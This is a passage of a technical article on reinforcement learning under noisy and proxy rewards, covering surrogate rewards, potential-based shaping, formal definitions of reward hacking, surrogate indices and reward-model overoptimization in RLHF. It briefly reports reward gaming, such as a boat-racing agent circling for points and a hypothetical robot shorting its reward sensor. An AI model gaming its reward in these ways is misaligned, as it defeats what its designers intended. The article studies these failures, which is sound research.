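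A learner that uses the observed rewards directly will choose an action worth 1 over an action worth 2, and more data will only reinforce the mistake. The surrogate values correct the ranking. An action worth 1 averages 0.5 × (−1.33) + 0.5 × 3.33 = 1, and an action worth 2 averages 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 3.33 = 2. Observing a 1 now counts for less than observing a 0, because the values only need to be right on average. An action worth 1 also produces observations of 2, which count for 3.33, so its observations of 1 need a negative value to bring the average down to 1.

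*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* proposes "peer rewards", which can be computed without knowing the noise rates. A peer reward is the noisy reward minus a second noisy reward taken from a random state and action. In the two-valued case, it averages J·r plus a constant, so Q-learning reaches the optimal policy by nearly the same proof as above. The constant raises the same difficulty when episodes can end. In Wang and colleagues' CartPole setup, every true reward is +1, so a peer reward with the full subtraction averages zero on every step and gives the learner nothing to learn from.

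### Variance and the number of samples

When the true reward is high, the surrogate reward has variance

*a*(1 − *a*)·(r₊ − r₋)² / J²,

and the same formula with *b* in place of *a* applies when it is low. In CartPole the variance is 0.44 at *a* = 0.1, 1.7 at 0.3 and 9.3 at 0.7. Wang and colleagues prove a general bound for rewards of at most R_max,

Var(r) ≤ Var(r̂) ≤ M²·R_max² / det(C)²,

where det(C) is the determinant of C. With two rewards the determinant is J, so the upper bound is 4·R_max²/J², or 44 for CartPole at *a* = 0.7.

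With many reward levels, the bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose there are 17 evenly spaced levels from 0 to R_max, and with probability 0.3 a level drawn at random replaces the true reward. The determinant is then 0.7¹⁶, about 0.003, and the bound allows surrogate values of more than 5,000 times R_max, but the largest actual value is 1.2 times R_max. Variance depends on the size of the entries of C⁻¹, and a small determinant does not always make them large.

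To count samples, Wang and colleagues analyse a variant called phased Q-learning. It assumes a simulator that returns a reward and a next state for any pair on request. In each of T phases the algorithm queries every pair *m* times, then updates all values at once. With S states and A actions, they state that

O( S·A·T / (ε²(1 − γ)²·det(C)²) · log(S·A·T/δ) )

queries are enough to bring the values within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. (T must also be large enough that rewards beyond T steps hardly matter.)

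This rate does not follow from their proof in every case. The proof has to estimate two things, the average surrogate reward and the average value of the next state, and it bounds the probability that any estimate fails by

2·S·A·T·exp( −*m*·ε²(1 − γ)² / (2(1 + γ)²) · min{ (1 − γ)², det(C)²/M² } ).

The first term in the minimum comes from the next-state values, which can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ), and the second comes from the noisy rewards. Solving for *m* turns the minimum into a maximum, so *m* must grow as

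(1/(ε²(1 − γ)²)) · max{ 1/(1 − γ)², M²/det(C)² } · log(S·A·T/δ).

The stated rate keeps only the second term, which is justified if M/det(C) is at least 1/(1 − γ) or if γ is treated as a constant. But at γ = 0.99 and *a* = *b* = 0.3, M/det(C) is 5 while 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the proof requires 400 times as many queries as the noise term alone would give, though a sharper proof might require fewer.

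Noise matters less under the corrected bound. At γ = 0.99, the noise term exceeds the term for uncertainty about where actions lead only if J is below 0.02. At any higher J, the uncertainty term dominates, and correcting the rewards does not increase the bound. The 1/J² factor reappears when γ is small or J is close to zero.

The paper's rate for undiscounted tasks, which grows as T³/det(C)², has the same gap. Values in these tasks can be as large as T·R_max, and the same argument gives a rate that grows as T³·max{T², M²/det(C)²}.

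### Estimating the confusion matrix

The learner seldom knows the matrix C, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the majority votes described earlier, one for each state-action pair. To fill row *i*, the program pools the observed rewards from every pair whose majority vote is the *i*-th level. The entry in column *j* is the share of those rewards at level *j*. The estimate starts as the identity matrix, which means no correction, and the program updates it as more observations arrive.

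This works only if each state and action has one fixed true reward. Wang and colleagues explain that if the reward is random, nobody can distinguish accurate readings of a varying reward from noisy readings of a constant one. Suppose an error-free sensor reads a slot machine that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The vote gives 1 as the true reward, so the program estimates that the sensor misses 20% of payouts. It then counts each payout as 1.25, which raises the machine's estimated average payout from 0.8 to 1. The learner will therefore prefer this machine to one that always pays 0.9.

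The vote also requires repeat visits to the same state. Exact positions and speeds almost never recur in CartPole, so Wang and colleagues grouped them into 80 states. They used 16,000 states for Pendulum, in which the program swings a pendulum upright. In Atari video games, where the state is an image, they treated 32 neighbouring frames as one state and kept the latest 1,000 such states. Grouping is safe only if everything in a group has the same true reward, which holds in CartPole because every true reward is +1.

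Keeping only recent observations lets the estimate follow changes in the noise. In a small test problem, Wang and colleagues changed the two error rates three times during training, between 0.1 and 0.3, and report that the estimate adjusted each time.

### The scores on CartPole and Atari

Wang and colleagues first posted their results in 2018, and the algorithms are standard ones of that period. Two of them, DQN and dueling DQN, are versions of Q-learning with deep networks. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that uses the next action actually taken instead of the best one. The cross-entropy method (CEM) tries many policies and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The policies were small neural networks trained for 10,000 steps, so the theorem about tables does not cover them. The score is the number of steps the pole stays up, with a maximum of 200:

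| Noise weight | Reward used | Q-learning | CEM | SARSA | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Noisy | 170.0 | 98.1 | 165.2 | 187.2 | 187.8 |
| 0.1 | Surrogate, known C | 165.8 | 108.9 | 173.6 | 200.0 | 181.4 |
| 0.1 | Surrogate, estimated C | 181.9 | 99.3 | 171.5 | 200.0 | 185.6 |
| 0.3 | Noisy | 134.9 | 28.8 | 144.4 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.3 | Surrogate, known C | 149.3 | 85.9 | 152.4 | 175.3 | 198.7 |
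| 0.3 | Surrogate, estimated C | 161.1 | 82.2 | 159.6 | 186.7 | 200.0 |
| 0.7 | Noisy | 56.6 | 19.2 | 12.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | Surrogate, known C | 177.6 | 87.1 | 151.4 | 185.8 | 195.2 |
| 0.7 | Surrogate, estimated C | 172.1 | 83.0 | 174.4 | 189.3 | 191.3 |

The sign of 1 − 2*a* predicts the collapse at 0.7. Pushing the cart at random keeps the pole up for about 20 steps, so learners that score 12 or 13 have learned to drop it. Averaging each noisy reward with earlier ones lowers the variance but leaves the bias, and it did not help on its own. DQN scored 15.6 with averaging alone and 195.9 with averaging and the surrogate reward.

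CartPole at 0.7 is still a weak test of the exact formula, because a much cruder change, adding 1 to every observed reward, would also restore the right policy. This change makes the average reward 0.6 per step and doesn't require knowing *a*.

At 0.1 and 0.3, the noisy reward already has the right optimum, so any gain there comes from faster or steadier learning. The largest gain is for CEM at 0.3, from 28.8 to 85.9, probably because the surrogate reward makes long episodes easier to recognise. Per step, the noisy reward averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.92, and the surrogate averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1.31.

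Smaller differences in the table mean little. With C known, Q-learning scored higher at a noise weight of 0.7 than at 0.1, and it often scored higher with an estimated matrix than with the true one. Wang and colleagues conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias makes the learner explore more. The differences may also be due to chance, since most of their experiments used only three random starting points per setting.

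On five Atari games they used PPO, a popular policy-gradient method:

| Noise weight | Reward used | Alien | Carnival | Phoenix | MsPacman | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Noisy | 1,835 | 1,239 | 4,609 | 1,709 | 849 |
| 0.1 | Surrogate, known C | 1,737 | 3,967 | 7,586 | 2,547 | 1,611 |
| 0.1 | Surrogate, estimated C | 2,844 | 5,515 | 5,669 | 2,295 | 2,334 |
| 0.3 | Noisy | 538 | 920 | 2,600 | 1,110 | 409 |
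| 0.3 | Surrogate, known C | 1,669 | 4,220 | 4,172 | 1,470 | 728 |
| 0.3 | Surrogate, estimated C | 1,543 | 4,094 | 2,589 | 1,591 | 262 |
| 0.7 | Noisy | 495 | 380 | 127 | 492 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Surrogate, known C | 1,806 | 4,089 | 4,970 | 1,448 | 493 |
| 0.7 | Surrogate, estimated C | 1,618 | 4,529 | 2,792 | 1,917 | 329 |

Estimated surrogate rewards reportedly raised the average score by 84.6% at a noise weight of 0.1 and by 80.8% at 0.3, though the scores in the table give 82.2% for the first figure. Both percentages compare totals over the five games, so the games with the largest scores affect them most. At 0.3, Carnival accounts for 70% of the gain, while Phoenix did not improve and Seaquest got worse. When C was known, the surrogate reward did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

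### Majority voting at a noise weight of 0.7

The scores for estimated matrices at a noise weight of 0.7 are hard to reconcile with the algorithm. Every true reward in CartPole is +1, but 70% of the observed rewards would be −1 at this noise weight. With 25 observations of a state and action, the majority vote would be −1 more than 98% of the time. The program would then treat −1 as the true reward and count 30% of the observations as false positives. Its surrogate values would be 1 and about −1.86, which average −1 per step. That is an unbiased estimate of the wrong reward, and it penalizes balancing more than the uncorrected average of −0.4 does. Yet the reported scores are as good as with the true matrix, and Wang and colleagues' plots show the estimated error rates approaching the true ones at noise weights of up to 0.9.

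The same observations can't solve this problem, however they are used, because different true rewards can produce identical data. A true reward of +1 with 70% false negatives produces the same data as a true reward of −1 with 30% false positives. Similarly, a game with rewards of 0 and 1 and flip rates of 70% in both directions produces the same data as the game with its rewards swapped and flip rates of 30%. Telling the two games apart requires more information, such as knowing that *a* + *b* is below 1, which rules out the game with 70% flip rates.

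The program may have used the knowledge that +1 is CartPole's only true reward. The noise weight could also overstate the flip rate. Wang and colleagues define C as (1 − ω)·I + ω·N, where ω is the weight, I is the identity and N is a noise matrix, and some choices of N leave part of the rewards unchanged. But in that case the average noisy reward in CartPole might have stayed positive, which would not explain why the uncorrected learners did worse than chance. The paper gives no explanation, so its results at a weight of 0.7 support the surrogate reward with a known matrix but not the published method of estimating that matrix.

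In their 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues state the missing condition, which is that the true reward must be the one observed most often. They call such noise "mode-preserving" and list it as an assumption of the surrogate-reward method. The method needs this assumption to estimate the noise matrix, but if the matrix is already known, it only has to be invertible.

### Later tests

In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) tested the surrogate reward on harder tasks with simulated robots. The states were too varied to estimate the matrix by voting, so they supplied the true one. The method did well on Hopper and on Reacher, a robot arm, but on HalfCheetah and Walker2d it did worse than PPO trained directly on the noisy rewards.

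These poor results do not contradict the theorem, which covers neither neural networks nor limited training time. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for them. One is that the method has a scaling factor that strongly affects performance, and its effect varies by task. The other is that C⁻¹R depends only on the observed reward. Two visits to the same state and action can therefore receive very different surrogate rewards, and the method cannot use observations from similar states to reduce that variance.

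The paper's method trains a network to predict how likely each observed reward is, given the state, the action and the next state, and takes the most likely one as the true reward. This is majority voting, with a network to pool similar states. The method came first, or within 5% of first, in 44 of 48 combinations of task and noise, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. It takes the range of rewards and the number of levels as inputs, but a second version that estimates these also reached 44.

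The gain in stability requires a stronger assumption. In the three-level example above, an action worth 1 produces observations of 1 and 2 equally often, so chance determines which reward appears most often. If 1 appeared 45% of the time and 2 appeared 55%, the network would converge to 2 however much data it had, while the surrogate values for the true matrix would still average to 1.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) builds on correction by inversion to train programs that operate a computer, using rewards from an automatic evaluator. It applies the correction within PPO, and the correction is unbiased only asymptotically, under a condition the paper calls separability.

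## Which substitute rewards keep the same optimal policy without being unbiased?

The surrogate rewards of Wang and colleagues equal the true reward on average at every step. Finding the optimal policy doesn't require this, because only the order of the policies' returns matters. As shown earlier, two-valued noise doesn't change the optimal policy in a task that never ends, as long as J is positive. Other proxy rewards are biased at every step and still lead to the optimal policy, for reasons unrelated to noise.

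### Bonuses that cancel out

Many tasks give no reward until the learner reaches a goal, which makes learning slow, so designers add bonuses for progress. These bonuses can give the learner a reason to avoid the goal, as in an example from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle has to pass through four positions in a row to reach a goal. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, the last move to the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting, so riding straight to the goal gives a total of 97. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move between positions, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. The learner can always raise its total by making another round trip, so it never has a reason to go to the goal.

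In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

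to the reward for a move from *s* to *s′*. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now costs 4. A round trip costs 2, just as it did without the bonus.

The proof adds up the bonuses along a path of N steps from s₀ to s_N:

Σₖ γᵏ·(γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)) = γᴺ·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Potential-based shaping adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the learner moves from state s to state s′. In the discounted sum of these bonuses over N steps, each intermediate potential is added when the learner enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The bonus therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, Φ(s₀), which preserves the regret of every policy as well as the optimum.

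When episodes do end, the term γᴺ·Φ(s_N) remains, and it depends on where and when the learner stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The learner is one step from both, in a state with potential 0. With the bonus, the first goal is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

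The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. In the bicycle example, the reward for the last move is then 100 − 9 = 91, and the total for the ride is 97 again. With discounting, a constant bonus per step is equivalent to giving every state, including the final one, the same nonzero potential, so it violates this condition.

Ng and colleagues also prove that a designer who knows nothing about the environment must use potential-based bonuses to guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Suppose that, in a task without discounting, the bonuses add up to 5 along one route between two states and to 2 along another. If the second route is truly better by 1, the bonuses make the agent choose the first. To rule this out for every possible true reward, the bonuses must add up to the same total along every route between the same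 two states, which makes that total a difference of potentials.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that people often read more into this result than it shows. Other bonuses can be safe under extra assumptions. For example, one method for episodic tasks gives a bonus for exploring and subtracts all of it before the episode ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises every change to a reward that preserves the set of optimal policies.

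The potential can change during training if the bonus uses the old potential for the state the learner leaves and the new one for the state it enters. But if an algorithm that stores and reuses experience recomputes only the term for the state entered, using a later potential, the potentials no longer cancel when the bonuses are summed.

None of this guarantees faster learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a tabular Q-learner that gets no bonus but starts with Φ(*s*) in its table, instead of zeros, makes the same updates as one that gets the bonus. Shaping therefore helps if Φ is a good estimate of each state's value. If Φ is exactly the optimal value function, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the learner only has to look one step ahead. With deep networks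 the equivalence is less reliable. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory this makes no difference.

### Rewards designed by trial and error

Experts usually write such rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied this with computational experiments and a controlled study of experts designing rewards. Both showed that people can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with another.

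The experts also tended to judge each action in each state separately, but RL algorithms maximise the total reward, so the resulting rewards sometimes specified the wrong task. The bicycle bonus is a mistake of this kind, because +3 for a forward move looks sensible on its own and the problem appears only when the rewards for a round trip are added up.

### Proxies that never favour a worse policy

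In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) require more than a shared optimal policy. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if one policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and gets a separate reward for each:

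| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Proxy prefers attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

These answers assume that the robot either cleans a room or does not. If it can also choose at random, the first pair becomes hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. Cleaning only the attic, and only if a coin lands heads, has a return of 0.5 under both. The coin-toss policy therefore has a higher proxy return than cleaning the kitchen but a lower true return.

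Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. The return of a policy is

return = Σ R(*s*, *u*)·visits(*s*, *u*),

where visits(*s*, *u*) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action *u* in state *s*. We can treat the visit numbers of a policy as a point in space. Because the return is linear in them, it rises in one fixed direction, which depends on the reward. The stochastic policies fill a solid region of this space, so from a point inside it a small step in any direction leads to another policy. If two rewards point in different directions, however slightly, some of these steps raise one return and lower the other. The pair is therefore hackable unless both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

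It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. Each of these sets still contains a small solid region, and the same argument applies inside it.

A finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, has gaps between its members that let a proxy differ harmlessly from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor gives them all the same return. The proof gradually rotates the true reward towards one that reverses the order of two policies. Before any order reverses, some policies must tie while all the others keep their order, and the reward at that moment is the proxy. The result is of limited use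 for most modern algorithms, whose policies are stochastic and change in small steps during training.

Even when the impossibility result makes a proxy hackable, the proxy can have the same optimal policy as the true reward. In the last row of the table, cleaning all three rooms earns the most under both rewards, so a learner that fully optimises the proxy also maximises the true reward. The pair is hackable only because the two rewards order some worse policies differently, which matters if the learner stops early or cannot reach the optimum. If the robot's battery lasts only long enough to clean either the attic and bedroom or the kitchen alone, optimising the proxy leads it to clean the attic and bedroom, for a true reward of 2.5, instead of the kitchen, for 3.

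An unhackable pair always shares at least one optimal policy, but the proxy may have other optimal policies that are suboptimal under the true reward. In the first row, the kitchen doesn't affect the proxy reward, so a learner can maximise the proxy while getting a true return of 2 instead of 3.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a conflict even if one of the two policies is so complex, and has such a low proxy return, that training would never reach it.

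### Predicting a reward that arrives late

Sometimes the true reward is accurate but arrives too late to learn from. For example, an online service may want to know whether a change keeps users for six months, but has to decide after a week. By then it has seen an intermediate outcome, such as how active people are in their first week. Statisticians call such an outcome a surrogate, which is another sense of the word.

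Let Y be the late reward, S the intermediate outcome and X whatever the service knows about a user beforehand. From past users it can estimate the average reward for each combination,

*h*(S, X) = E[ Y | S, X ],

and use *h* in place of Y. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give *h* its name and set out when this works. There are two main conditions:

- given S and X, the late reward is independent of the action (Prentice proposed this in 1989);
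- the relation between S, X and Y is the same for past users as for the new ones, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

The proof takes one line. For any action *u*,

E[ Y | *u*, X ] = E[ E[ Y | S, *u*, X ] | *u*, X ] = E[ E[ Y | S, X ] | *u*, X ] = E[ *h*(S, X) | *u*, X ].

The first step averages over the intermediate outcome, the second uses Prentice's condition to drop *u*, and the third uses comparability. The index therefore has the same average as the true reward for every action, so it ranks all actions correctly. Reading these averages as effects of the action also requires that nothing hidden influenced which users got which action, and random assignment ensures this.

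The index is still not a surrogate reward in the sense of Wang and colleagues, because it is biased both for users who stay and for users who leave. Suppose 80% of users who are active in the first week stay for six months, compared with 20% of the others, and half of all users are active. The index then averages 0.68 instead of 1 among users who stay, and 0.32 instead of 0 among those who leave. But if a change raises the share of active users from 50% to 60%, the average index rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and so does the share of users who stay.

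Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job training programme with nine years of data from four sites. They built the index from three sites and used it to estimate the programme's long-term effect at the fourth, Riverside, from short-term outcomes alone. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the estimate came close to the real effect on employment over nine years. Its standard error was also 35% smaller, because the index leaves out variation in the late outcome that the early ones don't explain.

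*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares the index with simpler proxies for learning a policy. After the first month, effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those on actual 18-month revenue. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

Both tests compare the index with outcomes the researchers already had. Someone who has to decide before the late reward is observed cannot test Prentice's condition, because no data set yet contains both the action and the late reward.

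### The surrogate paradox

Prentice's condition can fail even when the action affects the late reward only through the intermediate outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden factor that influences both outcomes breaks the condition. This can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which an action improves the intermediate outcome, which is itself beneficial on average, but makes the late outcome worse.

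Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce an invented example by Chen and colleagues about a drug against irregular heartbeat. The drug affects survival only through the heartbeat, and there are two types of patient that doctors cannot tell apart:

| | Type A (30% of patients) | Type B (70% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 98% | 2% |
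| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if the heartbeat is irregular | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if the heartbeat is regular | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a regular heartbeat by 62.2 percentage points, from 30.8% to 93.0%. A regular heartbeat raises survival by 30.1 points on average. Yet the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points, from 97.4% to 92.5%, because it mostly helps type B patients, who hardly need a regular heartbeat to survive, and kills some type A patients by disturbing their heartbeat.

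Prentice's condition fails because patients with the same heartbeat survive at different rates with and without the drug. Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, 97% of the untreated survive, since almost all of them are type B, but only 10% of the treated survive, since most of them are type A. An index built from untreated patients would assign 0.980 to a regular heartbeat and 0.972 to an irregular one, and would predict that the drug raises survival by 0.6 percentage points.

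Real drugs have misled doctors in a similar way. Tambocor suppresses irregular heartbeats, but Yin and colleagues cite a report that it killed more than 50,000 people.

Yin and colleagues derive a test that can rule out the paradox when the action works only through the intermediate outcome. It uses data on untreated patients, the drug's effect on the heartbeat, and the heartbeat's average effect on survival. If the average effect on survival exceeds a threshold, the drug must help. In the example, that effect is 30.1 points and the threshold is 37.2, so the test correctly does not rule out the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists another set of sufficient conditions. One is that treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones at every level of the intermediate outcome, which is false here for patients with an irregular heartbeat.

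### How often the sign is wrong

The paradox seems to be rare in the experiments that online platforms run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom did not see reversals between short-run and long-run effects as a common problem. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Researchers at Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

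The participants also knew of exceptions, often in experiments that changed the quality of what users saw:

- Facebook began to send only relevant notifications. Users at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group.
- Facebook also removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month their activity was higher by most measures, and after two years it was lower.
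- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

The evidence that reversals are rare includes few long-run results for experiments with very large effects, because platforms usually stop these early, whether the effects are good or bad. Two months is also too short to observe harm that takes two years to appear. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce and that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

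Even a few late outcomes can help correct the index. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that the index inherits any bias in its prediction model, and compares the index with an estimator that also uses data from users whose late outcome is known. For these users, the analyst subtracts the effect on the predicted outcome from the effect on the true one, then adds the difference to the estimate for everyone. This removes a systematic prediction error if those users are representative of the rest.

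The participants worried less about bias itself than about bad decisions, and they often preferred a simple measure, such as the short-run version of the outcome they cared about. But a measure that predicted well in past experiments can stop doing so once a team tries to raise it. One participant described a case where activity after 7 days had predicted activity after 60 days. A team could then raise 7-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, and it would no longer predict 60-day activity.

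## What goes wrong when the errors in a reward are persistent?

The team that sent everyone a notification every seven days would have found the same misleading rise in 7-day activity however many times it measured. Learned rewards can have the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The reward model's score serves as the reward for the language model. The people's mistakes may be redrawn errors that average out over many comparisons. But once training ends, any mistakes left in the reward model are persistent, because it gives the same response the same score every time.

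Rollouts are samples of a policy's behaviour. More of them give a better estimate of the policy's average score, which is

average score = true average reward + average error under this policy.

The last term doesn't shrink, however many rollouts there are.

### If the error is small everywhere

Persistent errors do little harm if they are small for every state and action. Let r̂ be the learned reward, and suppose it is never more than ε away from the true reward r. Over a whole run, the true return V(π) of any policy π and its learned return V̂(π) then differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ). Let π\* be the best policy under r and π̂ the best under r̂. The regret of π̂ splits into three differences:

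V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V̂(π\*)] + [V̂(π\*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle term is zero or negative because π̂ maximises V̂, and each of the others is at most ε/(1 − γ). The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ), the bound given earlier for a learner with a wrong confusion matrix. This bound cannot be improved, because if two actions are worth 2ε and 0 and the reward model assigns ε to both, a learner that breaks the tie in favour of the worse action loses 2ε at every step.

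In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider assuming that the error is small everywhere, but set this assumption aside because it fails in all their examples. In one, a program playing a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, hypothetical example, a household robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower, because this shorts out its reward sensor.

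### One rarely sampled action

What developers can usually measure is the average error on responses from some existing policy, called the base policy. A small average error is a much weaker guarantee, as a bandit (a task with a single decision) with three actions shows:

| Action | Share under the base policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 49.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
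| C | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The mean squared error is only 0.001. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always picks C, for a regret of 0.8.

The missing ingredient is coverage, which measures how well the base policy's data represent another policy's actions. For a policy π and base policy π₀,

cov(π) = Σ π(*u*)² / π₀(*u*),

summed over the actions *u*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under π is at most √(cov(π) × mean squared error). A policy that always picks A has a coverage coefficient of 2, so its average error is at most 0.045. For a policy that always picks C the coefficient is 1,000, and the error can be as large as 1, which it is.

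Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that regret must depend on coverage to some extent. For any method of picking responses with the reward model, there is a case in which the method's regret, relative to a policy with coverage coefficient cov, is at least ¼·√(cov × mean squared error).

Coverage also matters when developers reuse a reward model. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, note that researchers mostly judge a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. They found that such rewards can fail when used to train a new policy from scratch.

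### Pessimism about poorly covered actions

The error on action C could easily come from ordinary noise in the comparisons. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response with reward r₁ beats one with reward r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Suppose people compare a rare action only once, against the best action, whose true reward is higher by 1. The rare action has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, the data contain no evidence against it, so maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward the model allows. A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest fitted reward, then chooses the rare action and loses 1 in true reward. Its expected regret is at least 0.27, no matter how many comparisons people make between the other actions.

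Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a result of this kind for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The fitted weights converge only in the directions that the comparisons cover. In a bandit with four actions, the greedy policy has expected regret of at least 0.1 for every sample size *n* above 1. A pessimistic policy on the same data has regret of at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√*n* with probability at least 1 − δ.

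The pessimistic method first finds all the reward functions that are reasonably consistent with the comparisons. It then judges each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it, which amounts to

pessimistic value = fitted value − a margin that grows as coverage falls.

With the Cauchy–Schwarz bounds as margins, A in the table above is worth at least 0.755 and C at least 0, so the pessimistic choice is A.

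The regret bound that Zhu and colleagues prove depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The comparisons don't need to cover bad policies, which is why pessimism works where greedy fitting fails. But if they hardly cover the best policy, the pessimistic method will choose a worse one that they cover well. The method is also hard to apply directly when the reward is a neural network, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty RLHF commonly includes for moving away from the original policy has a similar effect.

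### Picking the highest score

In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. With exact scores, the best of 100 candidates has an average quality of 2.51. With errors, the scores have a variance of 2, so the highest score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Quality accounts for half of that variance and, on average, half of the highest score, so the chosen response has an average quality of 1.77.

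Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For normal distributions with mean zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If nine independent scorers rate every candidate, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to 1/9 and raises the quality of the chosen response to 2.38. Running the same reward model nine times leaves the quality at 1.77. Nine reward models trained on similar data fall in between. If they share half of their error variance, the quality is 2.01, and adding more such models could raise it to at most 2.05.

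With normal errors, more candidates never make the expected result worse. Rare, large errors behave differently. Suppose the scores are exact, except that one response in 1,000 contains something that earns it an extra 100 points whatever its quality. The average true quality of the chosen response is then:

| Candidates | Exact scores | Normal errors | Rare bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
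| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |

The scorer usually has no flawed response to pick among 100 candidates, but usually has at least one among 1,000. With 10,000 candidates, the result recovers slightly, to 1.50, because the scorer can pick the best of about ten flawed responses.

### Heavy-tailed errors

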